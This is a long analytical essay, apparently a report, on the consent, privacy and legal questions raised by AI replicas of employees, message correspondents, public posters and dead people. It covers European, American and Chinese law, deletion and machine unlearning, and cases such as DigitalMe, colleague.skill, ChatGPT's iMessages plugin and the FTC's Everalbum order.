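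Meta says the claims have no merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* (2026) notes that a judge refused to halt the layoffs while the case continued but hasn't ruled on the allegations. The reported allegations don't establish that any of the keystroke data came from MCI. If any did, employees would have had even more reason to refuse.

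### Twins of individual employees

Other workplace systems stand in for one named person. Viven, a start-up that launched in 2025, builds a digital twin of each employee from sources such as email, Slack messages and documents, so colleagues can ask the twin questions when the employee is busy or away.

Microsoft's DigitalMe is a gentler example, because employees set it up themselves. They import a template, connect it to files and channels they can already open, and adapt it to their work. It then answers questions in meeting chats, or replies to emails and messages when its user is out of the office. Each message starts with a label saying it comes from the agent. Microsoft's *Meet DigitalMe* (2026) reports that the agent handled 158 questions in one hour-long session, and that about 90% of its answers were satisfactory in early experiments.

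DigitalMe currently copies what an employee knows more than how they think or write. Microsoft wants to add memory and "behavioral context" so that it reflects each employee's working style and represents them more completely. An employee who set up an assistant could then find that it had become a replica. The European guidelines on consent would probably call for a new request after a change that large. An employee might also hesitate to switch off a tool that the rest of the team had come to expect.

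Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer in China, took four hours to write colleague.skill, a free tool that imitates a particular co-worker. The user gives it the co-worker's chat logs and work documents and describes how that person behaves. The tool can then write reports and review code in the same manner. Luo, Tang and Han report in *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working* that Zhou wanted to preserve a team's knowledge. The co-worker does not have to take part in the process or even know about it.

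The same article describes a former video editor, whom it calls Li Yao, who had recorded several voice-overs for her employer. The company had cloned her voice, and nearly a year after she resigned, former colleagues told her it was still in the company's new advertisements. Li now spends evenings scrolling through short videos, taking screenshots and reporting the advertisements to platforms, but new versions soon replace the ones the platforms delete.

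Li has a fairly good legal argument, given the Beijing Internet Court's audiobook judgment and the guidelines from China's top court, but her rights are hard to enforce. Yu Zehui, a Beijing lawyer, told Luo and colleagues that the few people who win such cases are mostly celebrities, and that their compensation often falls far short of their legal costs.

Someone whose writing or judgement a company has copied may never find out. A listener can recognise a cloned voice, but a former employee can't log in to check whether an internal chatbot was trained on their emails. Yu says companies often won't admit to using a specific person's data, and that proving a link between the copying and a layoff is equally hard.

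### Who keeps the twin?

Employers claim a workplace replica mainly because they own the work that went into it. Contracts often state that work products belong to the company, and in many countries the law gives employers the copyright in what their staff write as part of the job. Microsoft's description of DigitalMe doesn't mention who owns an employee's twin or what happens to it when they leave. A single answer wouldn't fit anyway, because the parts of a replica have different origins:

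| Part of the replica | The employer's claim | The employee's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, code and manuals | Strong, since it usually owns them | Weak, apart from personal details in them |
| Private remarks in work messages | Having the messages is not by itself a reason to copy them | Strong in Europe, weak in most of the United States |
| Cloned face or voice | Weak without permission, even if it owns the recordings | Strong under many likeness laws |
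| Style and habits of judgement | Unsettled, since people learn them partly on the job | Some under the GDPR, very little in US law |

Yu argues that a contract clause on work products doesn't let an employer use an employee's personal information or personality traits indefinitely to train AI. This seems right. A company that owns every report an analyst has written for it doesn't own the reports she will write next year for a competitor, though a good replica of her might produce similar ones.

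Wang Tianyu, a labour-law scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks a replica could infringe personality rights if the public recognises a specific person in its voice, image or way of using language. That would help a well-known presenter but not an accountant, whose emails the public wouldn't recognise. The accountant would have to rely on China's privacy law, which allows employers to use staff data only where necessary to manage staff. Whether a clone of a former employee can meet that standard is still in dispute.

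In Europe, an employer's legal basis for using an employee's AI twin may change when she leaves, because the company can hardly argue that it needs the twin to perform a contract that has ended. It would have to show a legitimate interest that outweighs the former employee's interests, and a person who resigns expects the company to keep her reports but not to use a replica of her to answer questions for years. In most of the United States, an employer can keep a text-only twin unless the contract forbids it. California's rule against vague replica clauses applies only to voices and likenesses, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that imitates an employee's writing.

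### The case for copying employees

Employers have good reasons to want replicas of their staff. When an experienced person leaves, colleagues can spend months figuring out why a system works as it does or what the company promised a client. Employers have long asked people to write handover notes, and a searchable replica could do that job better. A replica can also help the employee. Microsoft estimates that DigitalMe saved a presenter 60 to 90 minutes of answering questions by hand, and someone on holiday may be glad that a replica can find the right file.

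These arguments justify keeping a person's knowledge much more than they justify imitating the person. A chatbot can explain a client's contract without using the name or imitating the jokes of the colleague who negotiated it. Zhou's tool separates what a worker can do from how they behave, so an employer could keep only the first part. An engineer at a cloud company in Seattle told Luo and colleagues that the engineer's team had turned its shared security experience into automated checks of new code, without copying any one person.

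Skill and personality aren't always easy to separate. A good code reviewer may be valuable because she is suspicious of easy solutions, and an employer could reasonably call that part of her expertise. But the more of her judgement the company tries to copy, the more it relies on a kind of imitation that often fails. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were poor at predicting how the people they copied would answer new questions. DigitalMe's results were much better but still imply about 16 unsatisfactory answers in a session of 158 questions.

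Errors like these matter more after an employee leaves. When DigitalMe lacks an answer, it can flag the gap so that its user can add the missing information. A former employee no longer does this, so the twin may keep giving advice that she would have changed. Colleagues might also blame her for that advice when she can no longer correct them.

Forcing employees to be copied can also make the replica worse. Within a week of colleague.skill becoming popular, Deng Xiaoxian, a developer with a legal background, released anti-distillation.skill for workers whose managers tell them to hand over documents for AI training. It replaces the useful insights in a document with what Luo and colleagues describe as "correct but useless nonsense", and saves the real version for the employee. A manager might not notice until somebody relied on the result. An employer who wants an employee's knowledge therefore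 has a practical reason to let them refuse.

Pay would give employees a reason to agree. Wages already cover their work, but most employees agreed to theirs before anyone thought of making a copy that could keep working without them. Wang proposes "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value that their copied skills create. Companies already buy comparable expertise from outsiders. According to RTÉ, one data company pays clinicians on its medical projects up to $120 an hour to write diagnostic questions and assess a model's answers. A dividend would be harder to calculate than an hourly rate, especially where a system combines what twenty colleagues know. Even a generous dividend wouldn't make consent voluntary if employees could be dismissed for refusing.

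## What about people who were never asked?

Employees usually know that their employer wants to copy them, even when they can't refuse. Many other people end up in a replica without hearing about it. Some wrote to a person who later built a replica from the correspondence. Others published posts, books or recordings that a stranger used to copy them.

### The other people in an archive

For the Personal Imitation Game, lead author Wellyanto built a chatbot of himself using 4,637 conversations with 2,949 other people. They were relatives, friends, colleagues and people he had met through dating apps, and some had since died. He and his colleagues acknowledge that these people had not explicitly consented.

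He couldn't leave out their half of the archive, because a reply like "no way, again?" means little without the message before it. Dating apps partly did this for him, since they export only the user's own messages. But even a user's own message, such as "sorry to hear about the divorce", reveals plenty about the person who received it.

The researchers took a number of steps to protect these people:

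- Only the lead author saw the raw messages, which never left his own device.
- He removed sensitive conversations by hand, replaced names with codes, and deleted the list that matched codes to names.
- Google, whose model wrote the replies, received only the edited messages. Its paid terms stated that it would not use them to improve its products.
- A facilitator watched every game and could stop it if the chatbot revealed something about another person, which never happened.
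- The team destroyed the edited messages and the search index when the study ended.

These are good safeguards, but they can't replace consent. Removing a name protects someone from strangers much better than from friends. The judges in the game were friends of the lead author, so they might recognise a story even without the name. A company would also find the safeguards hard to copy. It can't put a facilitator in every chat, and its customers are unlikely to want it to destroy the archive after a few weeks.

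Asking all 2,949 people would have been impractical, since half of the conversations had five messages or fewer and he may barely have known some of the people. But the researchers' figures imply that the longest quarter of the conversations held more than nine-tenths of the messages. He could have asked the people he talked to most and used only the conversations of those who agreed. Nobody has tested how much worse this would have made the chatbot. Park and colleagues lost little accuracy when they cut most of each interview, so the loss here might also have been small.

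### Contextual integrity

Wellyanto and colleagues apply the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to their archive. The theory explains why using a friend's messages might be wrong even if nothing leaks. It defines privacy as information moving in ways that fit the setting where people shared it, rather than as secrecy. What fits depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which people share it.

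A patient who tells her doctor about her depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary. If the doctor told her employer, the doctor would break the terms on which she disclosed it, even though she did so voluntarily. Likewise, a woman who writes to a friend about a miscarriage hasn't agreed to let a chatbot draw on her message whenever somebody talks to it.

A replica can easily mix up social settings that its owner keeps apart. An early version of the lead author's chatbot that used only his WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved, while another that used only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. The final version searched messages from all six services together.

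One objection is that the norms are often vague. People have always shown a friend's message to a partner and asked what it meant, and few would call that a betrayal. Nissenbaum's theory also allows norms to change if a new practice serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Asking an AI system to find the restaurant a friend recommended is probably harmless by this standard, since it does what the friend wanted. A replica that repeats the friend's confidences to other people is much harder to defend.

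### ChatGPT and Apple Messages

In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages, summarise conversations, and draft and send replies. This gives ChatGPT access to the kind of archive someone could use to build a replica, though the plugin isn't one itself. The plugin needs Full Disk Access, a broad permission to read files on the Mac, and by default the user must approve each message before it is sent, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026).

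The user has to install the plugin and grant these permissions, but the people who wrote the other messages don't get a choice. Paul Walsh, a security expert, told Fortune that if he turned it on, everyone he messaged "will never know that I have a third party inside that application". He called the plugin one of the most dangerous things he had seen in technology and compared it to spyware (Sataua, 2026, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*).

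OpenAI replied that ChatGPT reads messages only when a user's request requires it, and that it doesn't upload or index the whole history. Conversations with ChatGPT stay on the user's computer by default. If the user chooses to store a conversation in the cloud, any messages quoted in it go there too, and may affect what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* points out that OpenAI processes the conversation whenever someone uses ChatGPT, even if it is stored locally.

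These limits reduce how much reaches OpenAI, but the other person still isn't told anything. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* made the same complaint.

Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought the word "spyware" was a little too strong, because spyware works without the user's permission and this plugin is off by default, but he still saw a significant risk. The Freedom of the Press Foundation said a contact could always take screenshots and store them with any cloud company, so your privacy depends on whether the person you are talking to respects it.

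Encryption never protected anyone from the person they were writing to, who could always share a screenshot. But someone who shares a screenshot has read it and usually chooses a particular message, while someone who asks an AI system to summarise years of group chats hasn't looked at most of what it will read. Walsh also distinguished between breaking a friend's trust and letting an outside company into the conversation.

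Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) lists a Claude extension, added in March, that is similar to OpenAI's. The Freedom of the Press Foundation suggested waiting for a version that Apple planned to build into Siri, which would hide users' requests even from Apple. That would help keep data from AI companies, but a user's friends still wouldn't know that software was reading their messages.

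Wellyanto and colleagues think messaging platforms should handle consent, because a platform can notify the other person, let them refuse for one conversation, and cancel access later. However, the plugin reads a copy of the messages on the user's Mac, outside the messaging service's control. Requiring everyone's permission also wouldn't work for old archives, because people who have changed their number or died can't be asked. The researchers therefore treat notice as the minimum and leave open whether access should be opt-in or opt-out.

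### Where the household exemption stops

The GDPR's exemption for "purely personal or household" activity probably covers a private chatbot, even if its owner builds it from a friend's messages. The exemption lets people keep address books and diaries without worrying about legal grounds. It only puts the activity outside the GDPR, so other laws may still apply. As Wellyanto and colleagues note, it doesn't give people permission to use a friend's messages however they like.

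The Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it held that Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, was not engaged in a household activity when she described her fellow volunteers on a web page, because the page was open to an unlimited number of people. In 2014 it also refused the exemption to a Czech homeowner whose security camera filmed the public street.

For a replica made from messages, the exemption would probably work like this:

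| Use of the replica | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| The owner chats with it on a private computer | Probably |
| A few close relatives chat with it | Probably |
| Anyone can chat with it on a website | No, by the reasoning in Lindqvist's case |
| It answers the owner's customers | No, because this is work |
| Researchers test it in a study | Unlikely, according to Wellyanto and colleagues |
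| A company hosts it for the owner's private use | Perhaps for the owner, but not for the company |

A company that hosts a replica can't rely on its customer's consent to use a friend's data. It might have a legitimate interest in handling ordinary messages. But if the friend mentioned an illness, the company would normally need the friend's own explicit consent. It has no practical way to get that consent from thousands of such friends.

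The company could argue that it only stores and processes the archive on the customer's instructions, much as an email provider does with emails about other people's illnesses. This argument is fair for a simple hosting service but weak if the company also trains its own models on the archive, because it is then using the friend's messages for its own purposes.

### Copying people from what they published

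People who post publicly have at least chosen to address strangers, but few expect to be copied. For *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) collected political posts from the first half of 2023 on X, formerly Twitter. The English data contained 930,000 posts by politicians and 17.8 million replies from regular users, and there was a smaller German set.

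The researchers kept only the most active users and trained a small language model to write posts and replies as particular people would. To imitate someone's replies, the system also received examples of that person's earlier ones. A separate model predicted whether a user would reply to a given post. It was right about 98% of the time in English and 70% in German, though the researchers had to assume that a user who hadn't replied had decided not to. The imitated replies were also much closer to the real ones in English than in German.

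Münker and colleagues acknowledge that the people they imitated had not given explicit informed consent, and that such models could produce convincing fake posts. They considered using fictional users, but they wanted to measure how closely a simulation matches reality, which requires real people for comparison. They therefore decided to publish only aggregate statistics, not the data or the fitted models.

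The paper contradicts itself, because the researchers promise in another section to release the raw and processed data after acceptance. The code is public either way, so someone with their own collection of posts could repeat the process. Even if the study needed real people, the researchers could have recruited volunteers willing to share their accounts, as interview studies do, although volunteers might behave differently from the users who argue with politicians most.

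Grammarly, a commercial writing assistant, had a feature called Expert Review that gave users AI-generated comments on their drafts, presented as inspired by real, named writers, journalists and academics. Many of them had not agreed to this, and in March 2026 several objected publicly. The company said the comments drew on published work and didn't imply endorsement. It first offered an opt-out by email, then switched the feature off. The journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action in New York.

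An email opt-out is a poor remedy when a product uses writers' names without asking, because writers have to discover this before they can object. The use of their names also makes their legal case easier, since American law rarely protects a writer's style on its own.

### The European guidelines on scraping

Web scraping means using software to collect material from websites automatically. On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted draft guidelines on private companies that scrape the web to train generative AI. The public could comment until the end of October, and the final version is not expected before the end of the year, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*.

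The EDPB states in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that neither a person's public post nor a website owner's failure to block scrapers counts as consent to scraping. Since companies can rarely ask everyone whose data they scrape, the board expects most to rely on legitimate interests instead.

Much depends on what people could reasonably expect. People can expect AI developers to collect their posts if they use an open platform that warns users about scraping, but not if the platform blocks scrapers and forbids AI training. The board also considers whether the person is a child or a public figure, and whether the post was open to everyone or only to some users. Even if people generally know that companies reuse online data, they don't necessarily expect every use of it.

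Opt-outs can strengthen a company's claim to a legitimate interest. As one optional safeguard, the board suggests a list on which people can object to scraping of their accounts on particular sites, even before scraping begins. But it admits that people find it hard to keep their data from scrapers, and that companies can't easily delete personal data from a trained model.

Two of the board's examples are close to replicas. In one, a company that collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator, and takes no steps to prevent misuse, can't rely on legitimate interests. In the other, a developer trains a text model only on openly available material that people clearly made public themselves, and adds extensive safeguards, including limits on how much the model can repeat from its training data. That developer can generally rely on legitimate interests.

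### Does the same reasoning cover one named person?

The guidelines don't discuss copying one named person, and several of the arguments that can justify training a general model don't work for a replica. For instance, the board accepts that a company may not have to notify millions of people individually if this would take disproportionate effort. But in one of its examples, a developer who trains a model on recent discussions among 5,000 people with known names and email addresses has to tell each of them. Someone who copies a single columnist can find her address and write to her, so they would have an even weaker excuse for not telling her.

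The suggested safeguards don't fit a replica well either. A developer can remove names from a general model's training data and still have a useful product, but a replica of the columnist has to be identifiable as her. An opt-out also protects her less, because if her objection is missed, the replica's builder makes a copy of her, whereas a general model's developer only includes her columns as a tiny part of the training data.

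Sensitive data create another difference. Under the guidelines, the ban on using such data may not fully apply to a company that collects some by accident despite its precautions. Someone who scrapes everything a person has written about their faith or illness in order to imitate them is collecting sensitive data deliberately. The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, which would often cover a politician's opinions but not a replica's inferences about her health.

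A commercial replica of a named person would therefore be difficult to justify on these grounds, though perhaps not impossible. Journalism, research and art have more leeway, because the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression.

In February 2026, 61 privacy authorities from around the world signed the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*. It expresses serious concern about AI systems that generate realistic images and videos of identifiable people without their knowledge and consent, particularly intimate images, defamatory content and material that harms children. The EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy* reports that the board's chair signed on its behalf, and the scraping guidelines cite the statement when they require a lawful purpose. The number of signatories shows broad agreement about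 faked images and videos, but it isn't evidence that regulators agree about chatbots that imitate how someone writes.

### Studying, quoting and parodying

There is a good case for allowing some replicas without the person's consent. A historian may read everything a minister has published, quote her at length and argue about what she would do next. A comedian may imitate her on television. Neither needs her permission, and a free society depends on this, since powerful people would refuse permission to anyone who might embarrass them. If every replica required consent, politicians might allow only flattering ones.

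Research is another reason to simulate people who were never asked. European law requires large platforms to assess risks to public debate, and Münker and colleagues argue that simulations can test different platform designs without involving real users. If researchers could simulate only people who had volunteered, they might miss the users who make a debate hostile.

Even so, a replica differs from a quotation or a parody. When a historian quotes the minister, readers can check the source and blame the historian for a bad interpretation. A replica answers in her manner about subjects she has never discussed, and readers may not know which answers have any basis in her work. A comedian writes a sketch and performs it under his own name, whereas the builder of a replica lets strangers generate as many new statements as they like, possibly including advice she would otherwise be paid to give.

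How much the lack of consent matters depends on the person and the use. A clearly labelled chatbot that answers questions from a prime minister's speeches, with a link to each speech, is close to ordinary study. The same goes for an obvious parody. Study and parody are much weaker defences for an unlabelled copy of a private person who argued with politicians on X in 2023. The public learns little from a copy of that one person, and the builder can usually message that account and ask for permission.

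## Can consent be withdrawn once a replica exists?

People who willingly agreed to a replica may later change their minds, perhaps because they have left the job that required it or dislike what it says. European law lets them withdraw their consent at any time. But by then the company usually holds much more than the recordings or messages they gave it, and may have shared some of this material with others.

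### What deletion would have to reach

Suppose a podcaster has a company build a replica that speaks in her voice and answers listeners' questions as she would. After a year she asks the company to delete it. By now her data could be in six places:

| What exists | Can anyone remove it? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|
| Source recordings and messages | Yes, though back-ups may keep copies for longer | The company, or a regulator that inspects its systems |
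| Voiceprint, written profile or search index | Yes, if the company has kept track of what it made from her data | The company or a regulator |
| Personal model | Yes, if it is a separate file | The company or a regulator; she can see only that the service no longer offers it |
| General models trained on her data | Reliably only by retraining them without her data | Hardly anyone outside the company |
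| Published episodes and videos | The company can take down its own, but not copies that others saved | Anyone, for the copies they can find |
| Copies held by licensees | Only the licensee can, unless the replica runs on the company's servers | The licensee or a regulator |

Even ordinary files can be hard to delete completely. In 2025, 32 European data-protection authorities looked at how 764 organisations handle requests to erase personal data. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), half of the authorities had concerns about back-ups. Many organisations had no procedure for erasing one person's data from a back-up, and some simply waited for a newer back-up to overwrite it. Others used weak anonymisation instead of deleting the data. The organisations came from many sectors, so the results don't show how well replica companies handle erasure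 requests.

The EDPB accepts that altering a back-up isn't always advisable, since a company may need an intact copy after a cyberattack. But the company should then keep a record of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the system. Otherwise the podcaster's replica could come back after a server failure.

A replica that works from a prompt or a search index is the easiest kind to delete, because the underlying model was not trained on the person's messages. The company has to delete both the messages and the index, which contains pieces of them. If another firm supplies the model, that firm may also have logs of the text it received.

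If everything a fine-tuned replica learned about the person is in one adapter, as with Alania-2, the replica is almost as easy to delete. Deletion is much harder if the company trained a single model on many people. In the fine-tuned version of the system that Park and colleagues tested, some participants' interviews improved the replicas of others. If one of those participants withdrew, deleting her replica would not remove her influence on the other replicas.

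### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data. The surest method is to retrain the model without that data, but retraining a large model whenever somebody withdraws consent is far too expensive. So researchers have looked for cheaper methods.

Removing the podcaster's recordings from a voice model's training data wouldn't stop anyone from cloning her, because instant cloning works even on voices that were never in the data. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), presented as the first study of this problem, further trained a voice-cloning model to produce a random voice when given a sample of a "forgotten" speaker. The model could still copy other people. The study also introduced a measure of how random the substitute voices are, because always replacing her voice with the same one would reveal that she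 was a forgotten speaker.

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes a way to suppress a speaker's identity without retraining the model. The method adjusts the model's internal activity while it produces speech, and it preserves features such as rhythm and emotion. Unlike earlier methods, it also works for people who were never in the training data.

Lee and colleagues describe this as a shift from deleting data to controlling the model when someone uses it. This block may give the podcaster most of what she wants, but anyone who runs their own copy of the model could leave it out. The system also needs some record of her voice to recognize and suppress it, so the company can't delete every record of it and still protect her from new clones.

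Unlearning in language models has similar weaknesses. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested methods designed to remove some knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. This rose to 83% when the researchers stored the models' numbers less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. Newer methods may do better, but the result shows that knowledge can remain in a model after it appears to have been removed.

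The podcaster therefore can't check by asking a chatbot about herself. If it gives no information about her, the company may have removed her data, or she may have asked the wrong question. The EDPB warns that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the model wasn't designed to reveal it. But a general model that has learned a little from her podcast, and never reproduces it, does her much less harm than a working copy of her voice. A company that can quickly delete the replica, but not every trace of her data in its general models, should still delete the replica.

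### The right to withdraw in Europe

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so a company that accepts consent through a tick box can't require a letter to withdraw it. The company must also tell people, before they agree, that they can withdraw. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful, including the year the company spent running the podcaster's replica. But keeping her old videos online is a continuing use, which also needs a legal ground.

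Article 17 adds a right to erasure. If a person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data, it must erase the data without undue delay. It normally has one month to report what it has done, and can take two more for a difficult request. If it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. The EDPB notes that a company that developed a model may also have to notify the businesses using it. However, the right doesn't apply where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression, an exception that would often protect a finished documentary.

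A "perpetual, irrevocable" licence and a right to withdraw at any time can't both apply in full. If the company relied on consent, the right to withdraw should prevail, because any part of a consent declaration that infringes the GDPR isn't binding. The licence might still settle who owns the copyright in a recording, but owning the copyright would not entitle the company to keep using the podcaster's personal data.

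The company may answer that it never relied on consent. If it paid her for a voice replica, it could argue that it needs her data to perform their contract, and Article 7(3) doesn't apply to that ground. She would then have to end the contract under its terms. The argument is weaker for an archive of private messages, which usually needs explicit consent that the person can withdraw, so a user who uploaded old messages for free may find it easier to leave than an actor who signed a contract.

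If a company used the data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or even the model. The order must be proportionate, so the EDPB tells regulators to consider factors such as the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach and the cost of the remedy. They can also consider whether retraining would fix the problem. A single person's adapter is an obvious candidate for deletion because the EDPB counts it as personal data and deleting it costs the company almost nothing. A regulator would need much stronger reasons to order the deletion of a general model that millions of people use.

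### What American law offers

The United States has no general federal right to withdraw consent, but some state laws offer part of that protection. Californians can ask many businesses to delete personal information the businesses collected from them, and Illinois sets a deadline for destroying biometric data. Elsewhere, people depend largely on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them.

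The best-known order to delete a model concerned Everalbum, whose photo app, Ever, sorted users' pictures by the faces in them. The FTC alleged in January 2021 that the company had promised to use facial recognition only if people turned it on, but that it was on by default for most users, who couldn't turn it off until April 2019. Users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union could choose from May 2018. Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its technology, some of which it sold to businesses. Until at least October 2019, it allegedly kept deactivated users' photos indefinitely, despite promising to delete them.

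The settlement, which the FTC finalised in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face measurements it had taken without express consent, and any facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos. Because the order covered whole models, nobody had to work out what each user had contributed or trust an unlearning method. It is a useful precedent for replicas because it shows that a company can be made to delete a model as well as the data used to build it. But the order came from a government investigation into broken promises, and no single user could have demanded it.

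In a more recent case, deletion came twelve years after the data was shared. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. OkCupid set no limits on their use and didn't tell the users. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified in April 2026, after OkCupid had settled with the FTC, that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai said it hadn't shared the data, but it is unknown whether models derived from the photos survive elsewhere.

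The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and OkCupid paid no fine. The settlement prohibits OkCupid and its parent company from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the agency "enforces the privacy promises that companies make", according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). Such enforcement helps users more if the company promised to delete their data than if it made no such promise.

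### When the company changes the terms

Sometimes the company, rather than the user, changes what was agreed. A person might agree to a replica under terms that rule out AI training, then find two years later that the terms allow it. The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a post on the agency's technology blog, warned that quietly changing terms could be unfair or deceptive. The passage quoted in The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (2025) gives the examples of a company that starts sharing data with other companies or using it for AI training, and gives notice only through a retroactive change to its terms.

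The agency had brought a similar case in 2023, when it accused a genetic-testing company of changing its privacy policy retroactively without properly informing customers or getting their consent. The company paid $75,000 and had to destroy DNA samples it had held for more than 180 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024). The law firm advises companies to tell existing customers about policy changes and not to apply them retroactively.

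A blog post isn't a binding rule, and the FTC's priorities change. The agency has since set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool. That case wasn't about changed terms, but Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* interprets the decision as a sign that the FTC will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI practice unfair. A user whose replica was used to train another model, without any visible result, might struggle to show such harm.

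The warning also does little about changes that a company announces openly. If an email gives users a month to accept new terms or close their accounts, a user who relies on a replica may feel unable to refuse.

### Is revocable consent only a promise?

Binker Cosen argues that revocable consent on consumer replica services is more a promise than a technical guarantee, and that its credibility depends on how the platform is run. Platforms often take great care in obtaining the initial consent, but they may also ask for permission to use the same material to improve other models. A company can then delete the replica without making clear whether the other models retain what they learned from that material.

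Users can't inspect those models, so they have to rely on what the company tells them. Suing may not help much. To find out what a company kept, a user usually needs access to its internal systems, which requires first persuading a court not to dismiss the case. But the evidence needed to support the claim may be on those same systems.

Binker Cosen also describes an all-or-nothing choice. Many platforms don't let people keep a replica while stopping the company from using their data for training. Leaving is hard because most replicas can't be moved to another service. The choice is especially harsh for people who have lost the ability to speak and use a replica of their own voice, because withdrawing from training might mean giving up the voice they use to talk to their family.

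The argument is convincing for general models, where nobody can easily confirm a removal, but weaker for the replica itself. Deleting an adapter disables the replica, provided nobody has another copy, and a regulator can check whether the file is gone. A promise can also have legal force, as it did in the Everalbum case. In Europe, people have a right to withdraw consent whether or not the company offers it.

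Companies could fairly easily replace the all-or-nothing choice with a separate tick box for training, like the one in YouTube's likeness detection. Unticking it stops new training on a person's data but doesn't by itself undo past training.

### Consent for a replica after death

A dead person can't withdraw consent, so what happens to their replica after death depends on what they decided earlier and on who controls it now. Some services let people create a replica before they die. News Arena India's *The AI afterlife* (2026) describes how customers answer questions about themselves, record stories in their own voice and perhaps upload pictures. When the company learns that a customer has died, it lets their loved ones talk to the replica.

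While alive, a person can decide who may talk to their replica, whether it may appear in advertisements and when the company must switch it off. But they can't judge how well it will represent them in ten years, after the company has replaced the model behind it. According to the article, a replica's answers may drift until it no longer resembles the person, and it is unclear what the family could do about this. The company might also sell the data or close. Customers can write instructions for those events, but a bankrupt company may be unable to follow them.

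Who decides after a person dies depends on the country. The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, but it lets member states make their own rules. France lets people leave instructions about their data, while Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death. In the United States, some states give the dead a right over their likeness. *A Right to Be Left Dead* describes a 2020 New York law that covers realistic computer-generated performances by actors, singers, dancers and musicians who lived in the state. Protection under a 2022 Louisiana law lasts for fifty years after death and isn't limited to performers.

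Because these rights work like property, they can pass to heirs, who can stop strangers from using the dead person's likeness but may also allow uses that person would not have wanted. About ten years after Fred Astaire died, a commercial made with his widow's permission showed him dancing with a vacuum cleaner.

StoryFile, which makes interactive recordings of people, has announced a possible remedy in *Authentic Interactions Launches Digital Likeness Directive*. The directive is an open standard through which people can consent or object to AI recreations of themselves. StoryFile points out that platforms currently have different complaint forms and no agreed definition of who counts as family. A common record of people's wishes would be useful, but only if platforms checked it, and StoryFile itself sells recreations.

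In February 2026 Business Insider reported that Meta had obtained a patent on using a language model to simulate a social-media user who is taking a long break or has died. The model would learn from the user's past activity. Meta said it had no plans to build this. If such a system were built, a living user could return, read what the model had posted and turn it off. After the user's death, someone else would need the power to stop it. Having accepted general terms years earlier to share holiday photos would be very weak evidence that a person wanted to go on posting after they died.

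Whether people accept a replica of someone who has died depends heavily on what that person wanted. In *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2024), the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki asked American adults about a woman in her twenties who had died in a car accident. When she had agreed to a digital recreation, 58% found it acceptable, compared with 3% when she had refused. 59% of respondents didn't want to be recreated themselves. Most people will die without having said yes or no, and these figures don't settle what to do in that case, but they suggest that a company shouldn't treat silence as agreement.

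The dead person also can't consent on behalf of the people who are supposed to talk to the replica. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), the Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska imagine a father who secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription so that his replica can keep his adult children company. One of them finds its messages exhausting and wants it switched off, but switching it off would break the contract the father signed.

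Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose that both the person who supplies the data and the people who will interact with the replica should consent. They would also restrict these services to adults and require companies to have a dignified way of retiring a replica. Requiring consent from both sides seems right for any replica that contacts people on its own, since a son shouldn't need his dead father's permission to stop receiving messages. When relatives disagree about keeping a replica, one of them could stop talking to it without deleting it for the others.

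### Investment and finished works

Companies can fairly argue that an unlimited right to withdraw would make some replicas impossible to finance. A studio won't spend millions on a film if an actor can have it withdrawn a week before the premiere. An actor could also use the threat of withdrawal to demand more money, and other people who worked on the film would lose out. If every licence could end at any time, buyers would probably pay less for them.

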